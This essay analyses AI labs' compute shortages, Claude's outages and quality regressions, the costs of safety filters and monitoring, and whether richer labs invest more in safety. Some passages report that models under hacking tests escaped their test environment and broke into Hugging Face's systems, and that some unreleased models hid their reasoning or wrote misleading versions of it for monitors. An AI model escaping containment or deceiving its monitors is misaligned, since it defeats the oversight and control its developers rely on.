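Users' complaints avoid that difficulty. The network-testing company Ookla analysed US reports to Downdetector, a website where people report faults, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its own median number of reports. In the first quarter of 2026 Claude had 39 such days, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). However, this measure is unfair to services that grow quickly. Claude drew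 almost no reports in early 2025, so its median was low, and by 2026 a fairly minor fault could draw more than ten times that number. ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025.

Even so, both the uptime figures and the Downdetector reports suggest that Claude was less reliable than ChatGPT in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast at the time, so the difference fits a shortage of computing capacity better than a shortage of money. The improvement by August also fits a capacity shortage, because Anthropic had added a large amount of capacity in May. But better engineering could have produced the same improvement, and uptime figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

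An earlier academic study, *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu and colleagues, 2025), found a similar difference. It used outage and incident records for eight services from three providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. OpenAI was also better at stopping a failure in one service from spreading to others, which depends on how a company designs its systems as well as on how many chips it has. Failures at both companies followed a weekly cycle. Heavy use could explain this, but so could software changes, which engineers tend to release on working days.

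### What caused the outages

When Anthropic explains an outage, it usually describes an engineering fault. Most of its services failed for two and a half hours on 3 October 2025. Anthropic attributed this to an error at an outside provider, which exposed a fault in its own systems (*Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*). In March 2026, routine maintenance slowed the company's main database for almost three hours and prevented many users from signing in, according to *Incident History* (2026), a copy of its incident log. Software that used the API kept working throughout, so a shortage of chips for running the models can't have been the cause.

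Anthropic posted nine incidents between 3 and 17 November 2026 and described only one as an overload. It lasted four minutes and affected two models. The longest-running faults included a problem with Apple sign-in and one at Microsoft that disrupted Claude's access to customers' email and calendars for about a day. By then, a chip shortage was evidently not the main reason parts of the service failed.

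Many of Anthropic's notices report "elevated errors" without giving a cause, and some of those could be overloads. Between 12 and 25 August 2026, Anthropic's status page listed eight incidents in which particular models returned too many errors. Four of them began on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, the hours that Anthropic had earlier treated as its busiest. Those hours make up 18% of the fortnight, so one or two incidents would be expected there by chance. This is weak evidence that heavy use contributed, because eight incidents is a small sample and staff may notice faults sooner when more people are using the service.

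ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that this was unusual. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the companies identified no common cause. They may have depended on the same supplier without knowing it, users of the first service to fail may have overloaded the others, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

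Even rich companies have engineering faults. Ookla also recorded disruption to AI users from failures at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 and at Microsoft's nine days later. Amazon and Microsoft are among the richest companies in the world, and many AI services run on their systems. Money can, however, buy spare capacity and duplicate systems, which limit how long a fault lasts and how many customers it affects.

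### Usage limits and peak-hour rules

Usage limits are better evidence of a shortage than outages, because companies impose them deliberately and usually give a reason. OpenAI temporarily limited image generation in March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said demand was melting the company's GPUs (the chips that run its models).

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on how much subscribers could use Claude, in addition to its existing cap for each five-hour period. tankenmate (2025) posted the company's email on a technology forum under the title *Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs*. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It blamed rapid growth in the use of Claude Code, its programming tool. It also blamed people who shared accounts, resold access or left Claude running all day and night, which it said affected "system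 capacity for all". VentureBeat reported that many developers accused the company of punishing the majority for the actions of a few.

Anthropic also gave a financial reason for the weekly limits. In a message that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted, it said that one customer on a $200-a-month plan had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of Claude. Serving that customer probably cost far more than the subscription brought in. Even at the 85% serving margin Anthropic reached a year later, $20,000 of usage would cost about $3,000 to serve, or 15 times the monthly fee. Money and chips both plausibly contributed to the limits, because Anthropic's serving margin was thin in the first half of 2025 and a few heavy users were taking up chips that other customers needed.

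In March 2026 Anthropic tried to move demand away from its busiest hours. Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) offered most users double their five-hour allowance from 13 to 28 March, except between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Before the promotion ended, the company began to count usage in those hours more heavily, so subscribers reached the five-hour limit sooner, though their weekly limits stayed the same. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Anthropic explained this change only after days of complaints, in an employee's thread on X. About 7% of users, and about 2% of subscribers to the most expensive plan, would hit limits they would not have hit before.

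The queue model helps explain why a company would do this. At 99% load, the average time in the earlier example is 1 second. If 4% of requests move to another time of day, load falls to 95% and the average time falls to 0.2 seconds. A rule that inconveniences a small share of users can therefore make the service much faster for everyone else. The off-peak promotion also suggests that Anthropic had spare chips at other hours. Buying enough chips to cover weekday mornings would have left more of them idle for the rest of the week.

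On 6 May 2026, Anthropic removed the peak-hour rule from Claude Code for Pro and Max subscribers, doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for paying users, and raised the API limits for its Opus models. It credited recent compute deals, including one that would give it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a SpaceX data centre within a month. This is strong evidence that a chip shortage caused the limits, since Anthropic relaxed them as soon as it had secured more chips. The company could clearly afford the chips once a seller was available.

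Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) also links the earlier shortage to a shift towards usage-based pricing. This pricing discourages heavy use and raises revenue, so a company might keep it after a shortage ends.

A lab can also ration compute by not releasing a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, but said it was holding back general release because of security concerns. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some observers questioned whether the company had enough compute to serve such a large model widely. Both explanations could be true, but if Anthropic lacked the chips to serve Mythos, it gave up little revenue by holding the model back, and the decision is weaker evidence of how much the company sacrifices for safety.

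### Weaker answers and the companies' explanations

Hidden cuts in quality are more troubling than usage limits because customers can't plan around them. A programmer who reaches a limit can wait or switch to another service, but may deploy faulty code if the answers get worse without their knowing.

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and a third made the system choose lower-quality output too often (The Decoder, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*). The routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour (Briefly, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*). One of the bugs affected a small share of Sonnet 4 requests for almost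 a month before Anthropic fixed it (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*).

In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic denied weakening the model to save computing and said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The details support an engineering explanation, since putting stray characters into answers saves no computing, and a deliberate cut would probably have affected more than a small share of requests. However, almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic, because outsiders had no access to its servers.

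A chip shortage might still have contributed indirectly. Anthropic gets more capacity by running Claude on chips from several makers, but its engineers then have to make the model behave identically on very different machines, which creates more opportunities for this kind of bug.

The complaints returned in early 2026, mostly about Claude Code. The most detailed came from an analysis that appeared to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. It found that from late February into early March, Claude went from reading several files before changing code to preparing much less, and that it made more mistakes and stopped too early more often. Nolan reported widespread speculation that Anthropic was making the model think less because it was short of chips. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing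 enough compute, but OpenAI is a direct competitor.

Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, disputed part of Laurenzo's analysis. He said Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning, which could make the model seem to reason less. But he confirmed that the company had lowered Claude Code's default "effort", a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gave a fuller account in late April and identified three changes, none of which affected the API:

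- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly weaker results and much shorter delays on most tasks. It restored the old default on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began to delete Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen again at every later step, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
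- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between actions. One later test showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

The second change was meant to save time and money, but an engineering error made it go wrong. The error probably also made usage limits run out faster, because the system had to reprocess text it would normally have kept in a temporary store. The bug appeared in the same week as the peak-hour rule, so some subscribers who blamed the rule for their shrinking allowance may have been affected by the bug instead.

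The first change matters most for the question of hidden cuts, because Anthropic made it deliberately and it produced weaker answers. The company said that high effort used too many tokens and sometimes made the model think for so long that the program seemed to freeze. The cut was not secret, since Anthropic announced it in a message in the program and in a list of updates, but many users complained that they had missed it. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

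Anthropic most likely lowered Claude Code's effort level because it misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed, at a time when saving compute made the change more attractive. There are good reasons to suspect that a chip shortage caused the change, since lower effort uses less compute, Anthropic was short of compute at the time, and many Claude Code users paid a flat subscription. But Anthropic restored high effort a month before it announced the SpaceX deal. If a shortage had forced the change, we would expect the company to wait until it had more chips. The peak-hour rule may have freed some capacity in the meantime, which weakens this argument but doesn't refute it.

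Throughout this period Anthropic maintained that it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be literally true, since anyone who changed the setting could still use the same Opus model at high effort, but it is of little use to customers who left the setting alone. A promise not to degrade a model would be more informative if it also covered the default settings of the products that use it.

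Anthropic's testing was also slow to find the faults. The company began investigating in early March, but at first neither its standard tests nor its employees' everyday use reproduced the problems. In 2025, too, it admitted that it had taken too long to notice bugs. Even an honest lab can't give customers much assurance that quality hasn't dropped if it has no reliable way to detect a drop.

### How outsiders test which model they are getting

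Customers who suspect that a provider has substituted a cheaper model can look for evidence in its answers, since they can't inspect its servers. A language model's answers to the same question usually vary, and each model has its own pattern of variation. A tester can send the same prompts many times to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, then check whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

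In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of this kind and applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Answers from 11 of the services differed from those of the original models, so customers who bought a model with the same name from different companies were often getting different products. This did not prove that the 11 were cheating, because a compressed model, different software or an unusual setting could each cause a difference.

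*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) later analysed several ways a provider could try to avoid detection. The provider could serve a compressed version of the model or substitute a cheaper one for only some requests. It could also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the real model, or withhold information useful to testers, such as the probability the model gives each possible token.

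Random substitution is especially hard to detect. Suppose the real model gives a certain answer 50% of the time and a cheaper model gives it 30% of the time. If the provider sends every request to the cheaper model, the answer's frequency falls by 20 percentage points, and a tester would need only a few dozen samples to notice. If the provider sends only a random tenth of requests to it, the frequency falls by 2 points, and the tester would need about a hundred times as many samples, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the difference.

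*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a cheaper test for relays, which are services that resell access to other companies' models. The test records a reference "fingerprint" of the model a relay claims to offer, then checks whether the relay's answers match it. The study covers 16 models from 10 families, including Claude and GPT. It includes relays that replace a model completely and relays that mix in a cheaper one. For mixtures, it estimates the share of requests sent to the substitute.

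All of these tests need a trustworthy reference. Testers can run the original Llama model themselves, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, so the only reference for those is the company's own service. Testers can tell whether a reseller's Claude differs from Anthropic's, or whether Anthropic's answers this month differ from last month's, but not whether Anthropic has compressed the model since its release.

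Tests of the API would also have missed the changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026, because Anthropic had changed only how the product used the model. To detect such changes, testers would have to use the subscription product as customers do, with default settings and in long sessions that include breaks of more than an hour.

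## What safety work costs and who decides its budget

A lab's safety investment consists of fixed costs, costs that grow with usage, and revenue the lab gives up. Financial pressure affects each differently.

The fixed costs of safety work include researchers' pay, compute for their experiments, tests of new models before release, and security for the lab's own systems. These costs are much the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a lab can afford them more easily as it grows. They are also easy to cut quietly, because cancelling a research project doesn't immediately affect the service.

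Filters and monitoring systems that check what a model is doing as it works cost more as usage grows. These costs matter most to a lab that has little revenue left after paying to serve its customers.

Forgone revenue is what a lab would have earned by releasing a model sooner or to more people. It never appears in the accounts as an expense, but it can be larger than the other two costs combined. A lab that needs next quarter's sales to pay its suppliers has the strongest reason to avoid losing this revenue.

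### Filters that run on every request

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced them, estimates that they added 23.7% to the cost of inference, based on the cost of the tokens in a random sample of real requests to Claude.ai. That figure already reflects the savings from building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

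The effect of this overhead on a lab's serving margin depends on how much of its revenue goes to serving customers. If serving takes 15% of revenue, a 23.7% overhead lowers the margin by 0.15 × 23.7, or about 3.6 percentage points.

| Serving cost without the filter, as a share of revenue | Margin lost with a 23.7% overhead | Margin lost with a 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.6 points | 0.15 points |
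| 60% | 14.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 88% | 20.9 points | 0.9 points |

Anthropic's serving costs were about 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026 and about 88% a year earlier. At 15%, adding the filter reduces what a lab keeps of each dollar of revenue, after serving costs, from 85 cents to 81. At 88%, the lab goes from keeping 12 cents to losing 9. These figures are illustrative because Anthropic's reported costs probably include some filtering already, but a filter of this kind was clearly much harder to afford when Anthropic introduced it than it would be now.

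The margin arithmetic assumes that the lab can get more chips. With a 23.7% overhead, the same chips can handle only 81% (1/1.237) as many requests, so a lab that can't rent more has to turn away the other 19%. On Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, filtering all traffic this way would have cost about $570m if extra chips were available, and up to $3.1bn in lost revenue if they weren't. The company could have reduced that loss by turning away its least profitable users or by taking chips from research. Even so, a high serving margin gives little protection in a shortage, because each customer turned away would have been so profitable.

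The later version is far cheaper, adding only about 1% to compute costs, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Along the way, Anthropic tried a design that read each question together with its answer, but it needed 50% more compute. The company reduced this by checking every exchange with a simple test and sending only the suspicious ones to a filter that uses much more compute. The test reuses numbers that Claude has already calculated while writing its answer, so it needs hardly any extra computing. Suppose the test adds 0.5% to the cost of an exchange, the filter adds 25%, and 2% of exchanges look suspicious. The average overhead is then 0.5% + 2% × 25%, or 1%.

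Most of the fall probably comes from the new design, but the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Anthropic calculated the 1% for Claude Opus 4.0, which didn't exist when it published the first figure, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model.

Anthropic's serving costs were $2.4bn in the first half of 2026. At that level, the difference between 23.7% and 1% is about $545m every six months. Anthropic reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the new system, which would have cost less than $1m at $500 an hour. Salaries and computing for the research would add to that, and Anthropic may never have intended to run the first version on all its traffic, but the research very likely saved more than it cost. A lab that cuts its fixed spending on safety may therefore end up with more expensive safeguards, or decide that it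 can't afford to run them.

Labs also monitor their own use of models. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. The cost to the company depends on how much work the system covers. If it covers a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it adds 2% to the total, and if it covers half, 10%.

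### What labs spend on safety research

Labs publish much less about their fixed costs. News coverage of Anthropic's prospectus includes total spending on compute and on research and development, but no separate safety budget. OpenAI has not issued a public prospectus, and Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Google DeepMind.

Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its prospectus. If he is right, the prospectus may understate what Anthropic does. A company about to sell shares has a reason to sound like a normal business, so the tone of its prospectus is poor evidence of whether its safety budget is large or small.

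The number of safety researchers would be easier to publish, but it can be misleading, because a lab could easily afford to hire a team and then give it too few chips to do its work. A team of 25 people at an average of $1m each would cost $25m a year. Anthropic spent $9.9bn on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108m a day, so the team's annual cost would equal less than six hours of the company's compute spending.

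The share of compute that goes to safety is therefore a better measure, though it is harder to define. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs regularly disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. Each lab would log every job that runs on its chips, classify the jobs, and convert different kinds of chip into a common unit. It would then publish the totals for serving customers, filtering for misuse, research that makes models more capable, other research, and idle chips. The paper's sample disclosure shows 64% of compute going to making models more capable and 4% to other research, but these figures are invented, and no lab has published comparable ones.

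Classification is the main difficulty, because a lot of work, such as training a model to follow instructions more accurately, makes a model both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Suppose a lab spends 4% of its compute on research that only improves safety and another 10% on work that does both. By their definition its safety share is 4%, but the lab could truthfully say that 14% of its compute goes to work that improves safety. A percentage that a lab announces without a definition is therefore almost impossible to check.

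### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety work. In July 2023, it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the company would use 20% of the compute it had secured by then on this problem over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that share. The sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but they agreed with one another, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A later New Yorker investigation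 put the team's share at 1–2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

The promise was much smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and AI companies' compute was growing very fast. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little at first and most of the compute in the fourth.

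Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its capacity every year. If the promise gave the team 20 units every year, the team's share would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. If it gave the team 5 units every year, the share would fall from 5% to 0.6%. Over the four years, the team would get 5.3% of OpenAI's 1,500 units on the first reading and 1.3% on the second.

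OpenAI may since have kept the promise literally. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI said in the original announcement that many teams, not just Superalignment, would contribute. It later described the commitment as one to AI safety work in general. Its compute has grown so much that a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 must now be a small part of the total, and the compute it uses for safety could well exceed that. But this would be a poor defence of how it treated the team, because leaders knew how the public would understand the promise and the team needed the chips in 2023 and 2024.

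OpenAI has since mostly promised procedures rather than a share of its compute. When Leike resigned, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised rigorous testing and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. The monitoring overhead of 2026 is also 20%, but it applies only to the work the system covers, and it is spent on monitoring existing models rather than on research into controlling future ones. In November 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access. The pilot programme appears to be much more restrictive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026).

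### Who divides the chips

Kahn also reports that OpenAI's leaders set each team's compute budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects between quarterly budgets, but senior managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions along with others.

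Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never went back to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to get it more chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be right, in which case the team's budget depended on its leaders' standing in the company as well as on how many chips OpenAI could afford, and more money would not necessarily have helped.

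In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under a single new vice president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left the company (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A reasonable argument for the merger is that an executive who controls the research chips can give some of them to safety without negotiating with another department, and can involve safety researchers from the start of a training run. But the same person must now choose between a safety experiment and a faster route to the next model, and a company that depends on selling new models will probably judge that person mostly on the models. This worry has a precedent, since the refusals in 2024 also came through the vice president of research.

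Safety researchers compete for chips with both customers and other researchers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. Giving safety researchers another $100m worth of chips would cost the company $100m if it could rent them, but up to $680m in lost revenue if none were available and it took them from customers. The actual loss would be lower because the company could take chips from its least profitable users first, but a shortage could still make safety research several times more expensive.

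The lab could instead take the chips from capability research, which aims to make models more powerful. That costs no revenue today but delays the next model. The economist Gan compares these two options in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), using a mathematical model in which a regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. Taking chips from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but the lab also spends longer at each level of risk, and customers wait longer for better models. It is better to take the chips from customers now if they would gain a great deal from those models, and to take some from capability research too if they would gain less.

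In Gan's baseline case, moving customers' chips to safety research early on cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk, so these numbers depend on assumptions and are much less informative than the comparison between the two sources of chips.

Gan also finds that a lab loses little by committing to a constant share for safety before it knows how well the safety research will work, unless that research also makes models more capable. If this is right, a lab can't easily defend a vague promise by saying it doesn't yet know what its safety researchers will need.

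A lab's incentives differ from those of Gan's regulator. A lab short of cash wants to use its chips to serve customers, and one afraid of falling behind wants to use them to develop its next model. Safety research doesn't bring in revenue this quarter or improve the product soon, so in both cases it is likely to lose out unless someone senior protects its share of the chips.

### Delayed releases

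The cost of a delay depends on how much of the lost revenue the lab can recover later. Suppose a new model would earn $5bn, spread evenly over a year, before a better model replaced it. If a rival's progress determines when the model is replaced, a two-month delay costs the lab two months of sales, or about $830m. If the lab itself decides when to replace the model, it can still sell it for a full year, and most of the revenue just arrives later. In either case, the lab loses less if customers keep paying for its older model during the delay. Delays are therefore most expensive for labs with close competitors, though investors may object even when the eventual loss is small.

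OpenAI accepted several delays in August 2026 while testing an unreleased model called Astra. The company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's safety rules therefore required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

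OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason for caution. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. As Constantin reported, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

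Two weeks is only 4% of a year, and OpenAI could use the chips for smaller training runs and safety tests in the meantime. Suspending the largest run may have cost much more, because it delayed a future product. Astra did reach the public, and OpenAI had released an updated version by November.

This is fairly strong evidence that a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in purchase commitments will sometimes slow down. But OpenAI had just suffered a serious and very public security failure, and a lab might behave differently when only its own staff know about a risk.

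Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that it will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. But by late November, a spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first major stage of training, for a recent model so that it could improve security. We can't tell how much Anthropic gave up by doing this without knowing how long the delay lasted.

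### Was Claude Mythos held back for safety or for lack of chips?

Anthropic cited security when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the decision cost it much less if it was also short of chips. Suppose a chip earns $2 an hour running an existing model and would earn $3 running the new one. If the lab has idle chips, withholding the new model costs it $3 per chip-hour. If every chip is busy, withholding it costs only $1 per chip-hour, because the new model would have displaced the old one.

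The timing is consistent with a shortage. Anthropic announced its large SpaceX deal on 6 May, and on 29 May Fortune reported that the company was saying Mythos would be "coming soon". But the timing is also consistent with the company needing a couple of months to build safeguards.

The way Anthropic restricted access is better evidence of caution. A lab that is short of chips but not worried about misuse can set a very high price and sell to anyone willing to pay it. This earns more per chip than selling only to a limited group of chosen users, unless the lab worries that a high price would anger customers or have to be cut later. Anthropic chose a limited group and gave up at least some of that revenue.

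Most likely, Anthropic was worried about security, and the chip shortage reduced the revenue it would lose by acting on that worry. If so, holding back Mythos is evidence that Anthropic would accept a modest loss for the sake of safety, but it is weak evidence of whether the company would hold back a model when it had thousands of idle chips and large bills to pay.

### Models that may be too dangerous to sell

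By November 2026 some staff at both independent labs doubted whether their companies should ever release their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models concealed their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A company that pays for software to read a model's reasoning gets less protection for its money if the model doesn't write down what it is really doing.

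Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion is keeping the strongest models for the companies' own use. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

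Both accounts can be true, because the employees described what they feared executives would do and the companies described what they might do. The sources were anonymous, and people worried about safety may have been more willing to talk to a reporter. But with more than two dozen sources at two competing companies, the concern is unlikely to be confined to a few unhappy employees.

A lab that keeps a model for internal use gives up the revenue from selling it, but the model can still be very valuable to the lab because it can write code, run experiments and help build its successor. A lab with plenty of cash could therefore withhold its best model from customers for months while using it to get further ahead of its rivals.

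Internal use can also be dangerous. Unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Forgone revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much risk a lab has avoided. A lab that withholds a model from sale but uses it heavily internally may give up billions of dollars and still leave much of the danger in place. Stopping a training run reduces the risks from both release and internal use, but the lab also loses the benefits of using the model itself, so we should expect labs to be more reluctant to do it.

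### Do customers pay for safety?

AI companies and their supporters often argue that safety work earns money because businesses prefer models they can trust. If so, a lab under financial pressure has a reason to protect its safety budget. The argument is plausible for problems that hurt the customer directly. A bank will probably pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data, and a software company for one that doesn't delete its files. Better safeguards can also annoy customers less. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, and the later one refuses 0.05%.

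The argument is weaker when the harm falls on people other than the customer. A law firm that uses Claude to summarise contracts gains nothing directly from a filter that stops a stranger from getting help with a chemical weapon, and it gains little this year from research into controlling future models. Customers might still avoid a lab after a scandal, but that gives the lab a reason to prevent the accidents that would make the news, which may not be the most harmful ones.

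A lab's margin determines how many new customers a safeguard must attract to pay for itself. If serving costs 15% of revenue, the 23.7% overhead cuts the lab's serving margin from 85% to 81.4%, and the lab needs 4.4% more revenue to make the same profit. If serving costs 60%, the margin falls from 40% to 25.8%, and the lab needs 55% more revenue. A reputation for safety could plausibly bring in an extra 4.4%, but is unlikely to bring in 55%. With the later version's 1% overhead, the lab would need less than 2% more revenue even in the second case.

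Some evidence suggests that customers care more about what a model can do than about its safety. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to users' dislike of several recent Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, which had raised serious concerns about hacking in August. This doesn't show that customers ignore safety, since many businesses may require a minimum standard and then choose the most capable model that meets it. But a lab would then have little commercial reason to go far beyond that minimum.

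A shortage of chips further weakens the commercial case for safety work. A lab that already has more customers than it can serve gains little from attracting new ones, though it may be able to charge higher prices. Anthropic was in that position for much of 2026, so any extra demand from its safety work would have brought in little revenue until it found more compute.

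## Whether richer AI companies do more for safety

Two opposing predictions describe how money affects a company's safety work. The first is that money lets a company be more careful, because a lab with years of cash can delay a release or give its safety researchers more chips without worrying about next month's bills. The second is that money intensifies competition. Investors fund a lab because they expect it to win a huge market, so the lab spends the money on getting ahead and its rivals have to keep up. Caution then puts a lab at a disadvantage, even if every lab has plenty of cash.

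### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the second prediction into mathematical form. Several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is c − s.
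- The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so the risk is 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

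Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the strongest is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team will therefore cut its safety and overtake if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which rearranges to s > Δ/e. The leader can avoid this by keeping its own safety down to Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%.

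Extra rivals increase the risk because they are likely to narrow the gap between the best two teams. If μ is 2, the gap averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

Information about rivals also increases the risk. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety slightly improves its chance of winning only slightly. Each of n teams then chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), or 1 if that is smaller. The table shows the average risk of disaster when μ is 2.

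| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% |

*Racing to the precipice* finds that a race to build AI becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities, a result its abstract calls surprising. This happens in the paper's model because a team that learns it is far ahead can't raise its safety above the maximum of 1, while a team that learns a rival is close behind has to cut its safety sharply.

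The risk is lower when skill counts for more, that is, when μ is higher. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a team then usually gives up a smaller proportion of its score to be safe. Raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk for two fully informed, fully hostile teams from 42% to 23%.

### Giving the racers more money

The model doesn't include money, but we can treat extra funds as extra capability because a lab can spend them on chips and researchers. Suppose the leading team has a capability of 1.5, the second team has 1.1, and enmity is 1.

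| Who gets more money | New lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.4 | 60% |
| The leader gains 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% |
| The second team gains 0.3 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Both gain 0.3 | 0.4 | 60% |
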